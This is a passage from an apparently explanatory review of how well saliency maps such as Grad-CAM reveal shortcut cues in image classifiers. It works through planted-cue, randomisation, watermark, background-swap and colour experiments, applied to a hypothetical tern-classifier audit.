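Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that these scores are a poor measure of what a map contains. They generated artificial heatmaps for a toy problem, some perfect and others pure noise. The known-cue score was 1.000 for the perfect maps and 0.965 for the noise, and the unknown-cue score was 0.991 and 0.996. Because the scores barely differ between perfect maps and noise, they are of little use for judging the maps in between.

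Their alternative is to train a second classifier, a detector, to predict from one map whether the network behind it depends on the planted cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy, with 50% expected by chance. The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the entire image. For each cue, they trained 100 dependent and 100 ordinary networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the detector on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each.

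With integrated gradients, for images of flat shapes, the detector identified the kind of network from 80% of the maps for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise. For rendered three-dimensional objects, accuracy was at least 98.7% for every cue. It stayed above 98% for rendered images that had no cue and came from a class other than the one with the cue. Cardozo and colleagues point out that people would see nothing suspicious in these maps.

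The noise result suggests that a map can carry a trace of the network's dependence on a cue that covers the whole image, even though it cannot point to that cue. However, the detector was trained on maps from 70 networks that relied on the same cue it was meant to detect. The warden has only one network, does not know the cue, and would have to guess it before training such a detector. So the experiment counters the claim that maps contain no information about unknown cues, but not the claim that an auditor will fail to find them. It also used artificial shapes and did not include Grad-CAM.

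### A white marker in the corner

The clearest success for Grad-CAM comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model and supplied with runnable code. In the experiment, a small network learns to distinguish cats from cars using 300 photographs of each. A second network learns from the same photographs, but with a white 5×5-pixel square added to the top left corner of every car photograph. The test counts how often the hottest point of the map falls inside that square.

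| Network | Test photographs | Accuracy | Peak in the corner, plain gradients | Peak in the corner, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The network trained without the marker scored 86.5% on clean photographs, so the fall to 63.0% shows that the other network depends on the marker. The first row of the table is a control. The white square did not attract heat there, although its brightness and sharp edges might have attracted heat in any network.

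The results do not contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. Suppose a 7 by 7 map has a value of 1 in the cell with the cue and 0.1 in each of the other 48. The peak is on the cue, but the cue's share of the heat is only 1/5.8, or about 17%. An auditor looking for a suspicious hot spot would probably notice that cell, so the peak's location may be the more useful measure for an audit, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the map is right.

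More surprisingly, Grad-CAM's hottest point was also in the corner in 92% of the clean photographs, which had no marker. Birchfield says this happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients over each feature map, which removes noise from individual pixels, and concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the cue is not visible. A bright spot on an empty patch of sky would certainly give an auditor reason to investigate. The result also shows that a map can sometimes reveal a cue in images that do not contain it, which Adebayo and colleagues considered the hard case.

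But the percentages do not distinguish between different causes of heat on an empty corner. In a map for "cat", the heat could correctly show that the marker's absence counts in favour of a cat. In a map for "car", the marker that supports "car" is missing from the corner, so the heat may be a faint leftover response that rescaling has turned bright red. The percentages also do not show how strongly the corner affected the score of any particular photograph. Measuring that would require changing the corner.

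The marker's fixed position probably matters too. The edges of the image can make a corner recognisable, so the network can learn to respond when the marker is missing from it. Reeds have no fixed position. Neither did Zhou and colleagues' watermark, and the maps often showed its absence poorly.

Cats and cars are also much easier to tell apart than two terns, and the marker was bright and present on every car in the training set. The experiment compares only one network of each kind. It gives good evidence that Grad-CAM can find a strong cue in a fixed place, but weak evidence that it is generally better than plain gradients. As an exercise, the textbook suggests shrinking the marker to two pixels by two or fading it to grey, which would be a good way to find out how small or faint it can get before Grad-CAM misses it.

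### Backgrounds and weaker links

A planted background resembles the warden's reeds more closely than a white square does. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) links the species of pet in the training photographs to the background. The animals and backgrounds come from separate sets of images, so a background cannot reveal which animal was originally in front of it. The class activation maps concentrated on the animals, but the classifier still depended strongly on the background. An auditor who saw those maps would probably have approved the classifier.

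Real cues are also rarely present in every photograph of a class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a growing fraction of dog photographs, then tested the networks on dogs without the patch and ships with it. Accuracy on both fell as the fraction rose, showing that the networks increasingly treated the patch as a sign of a dog. Such an experiment can show how often a cue must appear in a class before a network depends on it, and whether the maps reveal the dependence at that point or only when the cue is more common.

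In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a coloured block to a percentage of the training images, using a different colour for each class. They raised that percentage from 0% to 100% in eleven steps and trained a new classifier at each step. To measure how much a classifier depended on the blocks, they took its accuracy on clean images and subtracted its accuracy on images with blocks added at the same rate as in training. The difference was near zero at first and became increasingly negative as the rate rose.

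Tokas and colleagues tested methods that give credit to named features, such as glasses or blond hair, instead of producing localisation maps. They did not test Grad-CAM. As a classifier comes to rely on the block, the credit for real features should fall along with its accuracy on clean images. For their own method, Hide and Seek, the correlation between credit and accuracy was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on photographs of everyday scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither distinguishable from zero.

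Hide and Seek covers up a feature and measures how far the class probability falls, so its success is better evidence for changing images than for reading heatmaps. Its use for the terns is limited because nobody can cover up the lighting in a photograph. The experiment also checks only whether the real features get less credit, not whether the method identifies the block that has replaced them.

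### Rehearsing the audit

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their results that developers should do a "dry run" of the audit before examining the real network. They would train a network that is certain to use a known feature, then see whether the maps highlight that feature. The warden could do this with little extra work, using the same pretrained network, training settings and mapping software as in the real audit.

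For example, the warden could label the sixty photographs at random, add a slight colour cast to a strip of every photograph in one of the new classes, fine-tune on forty and test on the other twenty. The test is needed because a network trained on so few photographs might memorise the random labels without learning the cue. The probability of getting at least 18 of 20 right by guessing is about 0.02%. If the score is too low to prove that the network depends on the cue, the warden can add more photographs. These can be any similar pictures of terns, because the true species no longer matters.

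If the network depends on the strip but the maps do not mark it, clean-looking maps of the real network are no evidence against a colour cue of that kind. If the maps do mark it, the warden has learned that this method can find this cue at this strength. The warden could not assume that it would also find a fainter tint or a different sort of cue, just as Zhou and colleagues could infer little about hue from success with a watermark. The method might even miss the same cue in a network that also uses the bill, so it would be worth repeating the rehearsal with the true labels left on most of the photographs.

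A tint over the whole photograph needs a different check, because the altered region is the entire image and 100% of every map's heat falls inside it. The warden would have to compare the maps with those of a network trained on the same photographs without the tint, using several seeds to see how much the maps vary between training runs. It would also help if a colleague chose the cue and kept it secret until the warden had read the maps, since Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that finding a cue is much easier for someone who already knows what it is.

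## Do maps highlight things the model does not use?

The warden can rehearse an audit with a planted cue to find out whether a map marks something the network relies on. This doesn't show whether the map would mark the same thing for a network that ignored it. If every map highlights watermarks, a highlighted watermark is no reason to distrust a classifier. Similarly, a highlighted tern's bill is no reason to trust a classifier if the map of a network that has learned nothing highlights the bill too.

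### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and made a new map after each step. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Neither network can classify new images, so their maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

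Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps of ImageNet photographs did not change even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version in which Selvaraju and colleagues had seen the cat's stripes and pointed ears, also failed, so that detail may have come from the photograph rather than from anything the network had learned about cats. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

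When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird. But when they kept the signs of the values, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Many heatmaps show only absolute values, so someone looking at one would see the bird and not suspect a problem.

Grad-CAM's pass was also less clear by one measure, the structural similarity index. On Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM's maps were among the least changed by this measure, along with those of guided backpropagation. This may be because any two coarse, smooth maps have a similar structure, but the result is still a reason not to rely too heavily on Grad-CAM's pass.

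### Objections to the tests

Critics mostly accept that a map should depend on the network. They doubt that these tests measure the dependence properly.

One objection is that a faithful map should partly survive the scrambling. In the original toy network, the feature maps are empty except in the top left and bottom right, so the other two corners of the localisation map stay at zero whatever random weights the last layer receives. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that if the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain water, no later layer can make the score depend on it. When they scrambled the upper layers of VGG-16, lakes and grass stayed dark on the maps. In a ResNet-34, where some connections bypass the scrambled layers, even the logits remained correlated with the original ones.

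*When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook from the MICCAI Educational Challenge, illustrates this effect with one chest X-ray. The plain-gradient map from an entirely random network had a correlation of 0.04 with the original map. Scrambling only the final classifying part of the network gave a correlation of 0.34.

Binder and colleagues also show that noisy maps score well on the randomisation test. A method that coloured pixels at random would get an excellent score because it would produce an unrelated map every time. Plain gradients are noisy, which may account for some of their success. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of the image and measured how the class score changed. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than plain or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse in the randomisation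 tests.

The result also depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object in the middle, the map for a trained network should mark that object, but the map for an untrained network may mark it too because there is little else to respond to. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to label each pair by only one of them. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed on this task: it marked only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both pictures for the same network before fine-tuning and for a random one. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes that the outcome depends on the method, the network and the task together.

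Most photographs of terns have one bird near the middle, so the warden should expect the map from almost any network, trained or not, to show some heat on the bird.

### A recent use of the test

*X-Beat* (Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore, 2026) applied a randomisation test to a pretrained ResNet-50 that reached 91.9% accuracy after fine-tuning. The dataset had 928 images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), the printed traces of a heart's electrical activity, in four diagnostic classes. The Grad-CAM maps from the fine-tuned model had an average correlation of −0.038 with those from a ResNet-50 with random weights. The hottest fifths of the two maps had an overlap of 0.139, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.04/0.36 = 0.11.

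Tahsin and colleagues take this as a sign that training shaped the maps. It probably did, but that may have been the pretraining on ImageNet rather than the fine-tuning on ECGs. A network with random weights has had neither, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Repeating it with a pretrained network fine-tuned on shuffled labels would be more informative.

Another check by Tahsin and colleagues raises a doubt about their maps. They describe the heat as lying mainly on the traces, away from the grid and margins. Yet covering the centre of the image lowered the network's confidence by 0.599 on average, and covering the borders lowered it by 0.559. The average confidence of correct predictions was 0.768, so either mask removed most of it. The maps gave little indication that the borders mattered this much, even though they had passed the randomisation test. This does not prove that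 the classifier uses a shortcut, because parts of the traces may extend into the borders and a large mask can disturb any network. The team acknowledges that the wider image may contribute.

### One watermark, three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for false alarms more directly by checking whether maps highlight a watermark more when the network has learned to use it. They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions. In the tied version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, 50% of each had one, and in the third none did. They trained small convolutional networks from scratch on each version, with five random splits of the photographs and five seeds per split.

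The table shows the networks' average AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Training photographs | Tested on tied watermarks | Tested on balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

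The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the first row used the watermark as a sign of a dog. Those in the second row did equally well with or without the watermark.

Clark and colleagues then mapped every test photograph twice, once with the watermark and once without it. They divided the average heat per watermark pixel by the average heat per pixel of the whole image. The watermark's pixels make up 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means they receive 24% of the heat. The next table gives the ratios for cats with the watermark. Deconvolution is closely related to guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are layer-wise relevance propagation with different rules for dividing the credit.

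| Method | Tied in training | Balanced in training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The maps highlighted the watermark in every case, and most strongly for the networks trained without one. On the same cats without the watermark, the ratios were between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave the watermark a ratio of 1.79. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data had tied the watermark to the class or balanced it explained 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that heat mainly follows salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges, whatever the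 network has learned. The false-alarm scores in the later experiments with hospital tags also support this conclusion.

The figure of 2% to 3% makes the maps look slightly worse than they are, because it pools photographs with and without watermarks, and the watermark's presence accounts for much of the variation. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised the ratio by 1.10 for the tied networks and 0.79 for the balanced ones, so the rise was about 40% larger for the tied networks. With integrated gradients, it was only 13% larger (0.78 against 0.69).

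Differences of this size are hard to see in a single map. The published standard errors imply that the ratios for integrated gradients vary by about 0.24 from cat to cat. If the ratios are normally distributed, a random cat's watermark from the tied group would be hotter than one from the balanced group only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each ratio is already an average over five networks, so maps from a single network would probably be even harder to tell apart.

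Some of the heat may also be correct without indicating a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermark affected their scores. A map that marks the watermark may be right that it affected the score for that photograph, even though the network had not learned to associate watermarks with dogs. A balanced network might also detect the watermark to correct for the lightened pixels underneath. Clark and colleagues call a feature with this role a suppressor. Retraining the network to ignore the watermark could then make the classifier worse.

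The map might likewise have highlighted the copyright tag in the horse photograph even if the classifier had ignored it, so the evidence that the classifier used the tag has to come from the edits.

### Brightness and lighting

The watermark was both bright and sharp-edged, so either property could have caused the heat. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same photographs with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the lightest. The accuracies were much the same. For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, however, adding the watermark now lowered the heat in its area. Integrated gradients showed the same drop for the tied and balanced networks and no visible shift for the third group. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra heat, as an edge detector does.

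Much of this happens because integrated gradients and LRP-ε roughly multiply each pixel's value by its gradient, as Adebayo and colleagues pointed out in 2018. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, and the score rises at a constant rate of 0.5 as the pixel gets brighter. With a baseline of zero, the pixel's credit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. On the reversed scale, the pixel's value is 0.2 and a network that computes the same score has a rate of −0.5, so the credit is −0.1. The credit has changed sign and shrunk by three quarters in size, although the picture and the decision are the same. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) attributes the failure of integrated gradients in the randomisation tests to the same multiplication.

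Clark and colleagues also ran an experiment on lighting, which is closer to the warden's overcast afternoon, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the tied version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third version, all photographs had the same spread of lightness. Networks trained on the tied version reached an AUROC of 0.97 on photographs with the same link between lighting and class, but only 0.64 on the balanced ones, so they relied heavily on the lighting.

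These networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs, so the credit given to lightness could be measured. Four of the five methods gave lightness more credit in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, whichever version the network had learned from. For the tied networks, darkness was as good a clue as brightness, so lightness should have received more credit in both. Only Deconvolution behaved roughly as it should, giving lightness slightly more credit in both kinds of photograph for the tied networks and showing no visible effect for the others.

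An ordinary heatmap combines the colour channels, so it would show even less. If the warden photographed the common terns in sunshine and the Forster's terns under cloud, maps made with integrated gradients could differ between the species even if the classifier ignored the light, because white feathers have higher pixel values in the sun. If the classifier used the dull light as a sign of Forster's tern, the maps would tend to give the darker pixels less credit for it.

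### Does Grad-CAM have the same fault?

Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. They also took absolute values, which discards the signs that had changed first in the 2018 tests. With the signs kept, a watermark that consistently counts towards "dog" might look different from one that sometimes counts for it and sometimes against it, but with absolute values the two look the same. Their networks were small, started from random weights and had 6,720 training photographs each, and cats and dogs are not similar classes. For these reasons, their figures do not transfer directly to a pretrained network fine-tuned on sixty terns.

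Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, ran a comparable experiment that did include Grad-CAM. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with every object appearing equally often in every scene. They then fine-tuned all the layers of two pretrained ResNet-50s, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. The scene network had 94.0% accuracy with the objects present and 95.5% without them, so the objects did not help it. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks in the heat on the object, and only the concept test TCAV separated the networks better.

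In another series, they pasted a dog into every picture of one scene class, then of two classes, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests had the dog, the model used it as a shortcut, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had the dog, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. As the dog became less important, Grad-CAM highlighted it less. The maps from the other methods changed much less, and guided backpropagation always showed the dog's outline.

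Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the logits almost unchanged. Most methods still gave the dog's area much more heat in over 80% of the pictures. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the exceptions.

Grad-CAM did considerably better in these tests, which used fine-tuned networks, than the methods Clark and colleagues tested did in theirs. Birchfield's experiment agrees with these results, since Grad-CAM's hottest point never fell on the white marker when the network had trained without it. But Yang and Kim used objects that took up a third to a half of the scene, at least 10,000 pictures for each series, and scenes that were easy to tell apart. None of this shows how often Grad-CAM highlights small cues that the network does not use when it is trained on a small collection of similar birds.

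Grad-CAM can also highlight a salient feature that has a small weight, because it multiplies each feature map by its weight and a strong response can make up the difference. For example, a lettering filter with a value of 10 on a watermark and a weight of 0.1 adds as much heat as a bill filter with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.5. In a ResNet, that heat is a real part of the logit, but a difference map with *γ* = 1 would remove it if the watermark raised both species' logits equally.

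### Choosing a network for comparison

High heat on a watermark is evidence that a network relies on it only if the heat is higher than it would be for a network with no reason to use the watermark. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that an average heat of, say, 15 on part of an image means little until it is compared with the heat from another version of the network or on another part of the image. They trained one network on photographs in which each action had its usual setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and another with some photographs from other settings mixed in. The second network's maps showed more heat on the people and generally less on the rocks and water.

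The same need arises with methods that look inside the network. *ICON decomposition* (2026) added the outline of a microscope lens to photographs of skin. The early layers of both a clean network and one trained with the lens as a shortcut encoded the outline, simply because it was in the test images. Comparing the two networks layer by layer showed which one the shortcut had affected.

Clark and colleagues' results show that a network trained on photographs without the watermark can be a misleading comparison. With integrated gradients, the watermark had a ratio of 2.44 for networks trained without it and 1.89 for those that relied on it. An auditor who compared these two would conclude that the second group relied on the watermark less than normal, and might clear it. Comparing with the balanced networks, which had a ratio of 1.72, gives the right answer. The comparison network should therefore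 be trained on images that contain the cue, but with no link between the cue and the class.

The warden can arrange this even if every photograph of a Forster's tern has a watermark that is difficult to erase. Pasting the same watermark onto all the common tern photographs breaks the link between watermark and species just as well, provided the copies look like the originals. The warden would then fine-tune a second network from the same pretrained weights with the same settings, and make maps of the same photographs with both networks. For lighting, randomly shifting the brightness and colour of every training photograph would weaken the link with species, although a tint may hardly show up in either network's maps.

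The share of total heat that falls on the watermark is a better measure to compare than brightness, because rescaling can make two heatmaps look equally bright. Training each version with several seeds also helps, because if the share varies as much between seeds as between the two versions, the maps give no evidence that the classifier relies on the watermark.

Such a result would not show that the classifier is sound, either. In the MICCAI notebook, a network learned to recognise pneumonia from a small bright square in a corner of the X-ray. Its accuracy was 100% with the squares and 67% without them. On the X-ray that the notebook examines, the square covered 1.6% of the image and received 2.0% of Grad-CAM's heat, only slightly more than it would have received if the heat were spread evenly. Occlusion put almost all of its heat on the square.

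## Testing for background and colour cues by changing the images

Occlusion revealed the square on the X-ray by changing the image. The warden can similarly test a suspected cue, such as reeds or an overcast tint, by altering it in every test photograph and comparing the predictions before and after. This also works for cues that have no position in the image, such as the tint.

Accuracy is the simplest measure, but it changes only when an edit flips an answer. If an edit lowers the probability of common tern from 99% to 60%, the answer stays the same, although the difference between the two logits shrinks from 4.6 to 0.4. Recording that difference for each photograph is useful when the test set is small.

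### Covering the bird

If the classifier still tells the species apart after the warden has covered every bird, it must be using what remains in the image. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) covered the objects in ImageNet photographs with white patches and tested 32 networks. A ResNet-18 labelled 0.89% of the photographs correctly and one of the most accurate networks labelled 5.88% correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

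Guessing between two tern species gives 50% accuracy. If the classifier scores well above that with the bird covered, it can use the surroundings alone to distinguish the species. This does not show how much it relies on the surroundings when the bird is visible. A patch that follows the bird's outline preserves its size and posture, which could also reveal the species. A rectangle of the same size in every photograph is safer.

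Even if accuracy is near 50%, the classifier may still be using the reeds. The patches may make it assign every photograph to the same species, which gives exactly 50% if there are equal numbers of each, even if the reeds still shift the logits. That shift would be visible in the logit differences. The test also cannot rule out that the classifier detects a tint on the feathers, because the patch hides them.

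A related test is to train a new classifier on parts of the images that should be uninformative, as Noyan did with eight background pixels. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe earlier experiments that used blank patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Using these patches, a network correctly identified people in a collection of face photographs 87.8% of the time, when chance accuracy was 3.57%. It classified endoscopy images correctly 30.75% of the time, when chance accuracy was 12.5%. For collections without blank areas, they propose applying a median filter, a Fourier transform or similar operations to whole images, because these affect the visible content and the background noise differently.

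In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) cut five patches of the same size from every image in 13 collections of cancer images, one from each corner and one from the centre. They trained four kinds of network on each set of patches, and some networks reached 93% accuracy.

Many of these figures are less alarming than they look, because Okonoda and colleagues treat 50% as chance even where one class is much more common. On breast ultrasound images, VGG-16 scored about 73.08% on four of the five sets of patches, which a classifier would score by always choosing the more common class. Runs with equal class sizes are better evidence. With 405 microscope images of breast tissue per class, most networks still scored 70–80% on the patches, and with 458 skin images per class, many scored above 90%.

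Even these runs call for some caution. In a similar run on bowel tissue, a network reached 81% accuracy by labelling every image as cancer, so the test images cannot have been balanced. A patch of stained tissue may also carry real information about the disease. The full breast tissue collection has 7,909 images from only 82 patients, so a network might recognise a patient's stain if the same patient appears in both the training and test sets.

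A good score on patches shows only that the cue is in the collection. To find out whether a classifier trained on whole images uses it, the warden has to test the original classifier.

### Swapping backgrounds

The warden could cut out each common tern and paste it onto the background from a Forster's tern photograph, and vice versa. If the predictions follow the background, the classifier relies on it. Accuracy below 50% would be especially strong evidence of this, because an edit that only made the photographs hard to read should push accuracy towards 50% and no lower. If the predictions hardly change, the swapped backgrounds have little influence. The test can't show whether the classifier relies on the light on the feathers or the size of the bird in the frame, because both are pasted along with the bird.

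ImageNet-9, a background-swap benchmark from 2020, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and gives each object a background from the same class, a random class, or the next class in a fixed order. Adhikari and Mopuri (2024) used it in *Lost in Context* to compare a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet with one trained only on ImageNet-9.

| Background | Accuracy, trained on ImageNet | Accuracy, trained on ImageNet-9 |
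|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Same class | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| Random class | 83.8% | 76.2% |
| Next class | 82.1% | 72.2% |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, but switching from same-class to random backgrounds lowers the first network's accuracy by 5.8 points and the second's by 14.5. About half of the first network's total drop with random backgrounds occurs even when the new background comes from the right class, so a misleading background cannot explain that half. Adhikari and Mopuri also made maps with five methods, including Grad-CAM. The share of heat on the background stayed fairly stable across the versions of the images, even though accuracy changed.

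Accuracy also depends on which background goes behind which object. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object, such as cars and cats, onto eight kinds of background. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find which of the 40,320 possible one-to-one pairings gave the lowest accuracy, then tested that pairing on other classifiers and new photographs. Over the 14 classifiers that pasting alone hardly affected, accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one.

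Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, contributed most to this difference. After Li removed those objects and backgrounds, the remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points. A random swap can therefore miss a background that greatly lowers accuracy, and an average over many backgrounds can hide it. However, trying many backgrounds and reporting only the worst exaggerates the effect. On the photographs Li used to choose the pairing, the drop was 7.4 points, but a lower bound that accounted for the search over pairings was only 1.3 points. The warden should look for the worst background on some photographs and confirm its effect on others.

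### Adding noise to one region

Another way to test the background is to leave everything in place and degrade one region. For this purpose, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with the object outlined in each. They froze a range of pretrained networks and trained a new last layer on each, which gave accuracies above 90%. They then added random noise at seven strengths, either to the object or to everything around it.

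Let *a*_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object, *a*_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and *ā* their mean. The relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

RFS = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, the mean is 70% and the gap could be at most 60 points (100% and 40%), so the score is 20/60, or 0.33. A positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

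The scores differed widely between networks. ResNets trained to withstand deliberately misleading images scored much lower than ordinary ResNets, so they depended more on the background. The Grad-CAM maps showed little of this difference. Moayeri and colleagues kept the pixels above half of each map's maximum and measured their overlap with the object's outline, and the average overlap was similar for all the networks. Someone who compared only the maps would have concluded that the networks depended on the background about equally.

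The noise test is also an imperfect reference. Each feature map cell draws on a wide area, so noise around a bird can disturb the cells on the bird itself, and a fall in accuracy need not mean that the classifier used the background as evidence for a species. But the test does measure real changes in the predictions. The maps were more useful for finding possible background cues. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted the photographs by how little the heat favoured the object, they found water behind ships, and twigs and feeders around birds.

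Blurring the background works in the same way and has the same weakness. Blurred reeds are still a greenish-brown area, and moderate noise leaves the average colour nearly unchanged. If the predictions stay the same, the classifier doesn't need the fine detail of the reeds, but it may still use their colour.

### Testing colour

Maps cannot replace colour tests because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. They also did poorly in the experiments with planted hue shifts and altered lightness.

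The simplest test is to convert the test photographs to greyscale. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with photographs in 16 broad categories. A ResNet-50 kept 92% of its original accuracy, MobileNetV3 86% and EfficientNet 99%. Pretrained networks fine-tuned on collections such as flowers and pets also lost little. Networks trained from scratch on medical images lost a lot on most collections, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues rescaled the accuracies so that chance became 0 and the original accuracy became 1. On that scale, a two-class network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% scores (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.5.

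Colour may matter more when the classes look alike. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) describes a small test on photographs of maples and oaks, with colours changed by hand. When three maples in autumn colours were recoloured green, a ResNet-50 classified two as oaks and one as a willow. Recolouring five oaks led the model to classify two as maples and raised the probability of maple for the other three. Ten photographs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that colour can change which of several similar classes the model predicts.

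If the tern classifier is less accurate on greyscale photographs, the cause could be the loss of background colour or of bill colour, which it is meant to use. The warden should therefore remove the colour from the background and the bird separately. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports a similar test on models that answer questions about images. On multiple-choice questions about flowers, Qwen2.5-VL scored 95.7% with the original photographs, 94.0% with grey backgrounds and 83.1% with altered flower colours, so the flower's colour mattered far more than the background.

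If converting the images to greyscale makes no difference, the classifier does not need colour, but it may still use the dimness and low contrast of an overcast day. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that even after greyscale conversion, simple classifiers could predict an object's usual colour from a network's features, presumably because the network recognised the object. This limitation of the test matters less for a tint, which the network cannot infer from the species.

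Retraining on greyscale photographs is a different test, which shows whether colour is necessary for the task. In *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026), bird classifiers did only slightly better with colour than without it. However, a classifier that doesn't need colour may still use it when it is available.

Rotating the hue keeps the image in colour but moves each colour around the colour circle, so that red becomes orange, then yellow, and so on. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measures accuracy at steps of 36 degrees. Pure white, grey and black have no hue and don't change, but a faint blue cast on white feathers can become a faint yellow one. If small hue rotations of the background and plumage, but not the bill, change the predictions, the classifier is sensitive to tints. If they don't, it may still respond to how strong or dark the tint is.

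To test a specific difference between two outings, the warden can match their colour statistics. For each colour channel, let *μ* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of the pixels in the photograph, and *μ*_t and *σ*_t those of a target photograph. Each pixel value *x* becomes

*x*′ = *μ*_t + (*x* − *μ*) *σ*_t/*σ*

After matching, the photograph has the same average colour and contrast as the target. If giving common terns the colours of a Forster's tern outing makes the classifier label them Forster's terns, it relies on those colours. If its predictions don't change, it does not rely on the average colour or overall contrast, though it may use colours in particular places. The average depends on what is in the picture, so matching a photograph of reeds to one of sand also shifts the colour of the bill. Targets with similar scenery are therefore better.

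The warden can also test how useful colour could be as a shortcut, without using the network. To do this, the warden trains a linear classifier on the average red, green and blue values of each photograph, keeping all photographs from an outing on the same side of the split. Average colour can be related to labels in unexpected ways. For example, *From Global to Local* (2025) cites a finding that the gender of people in image collections correlates with the average colour of the image.

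If this classifier does no better than chance on new outings, average colour is an unlikely shortcut, though more complicated colour patterns remain possible. If the classifier scores 80%, average colour could serve as a shortcut, but the network may not use it. To check, one can compare the network's accuracy on photographs whose average colour predicts the right species with its accuracy on those whose average colour predicts the wrong one. A large gap would suggest that the network uses colour or something correlated with it.

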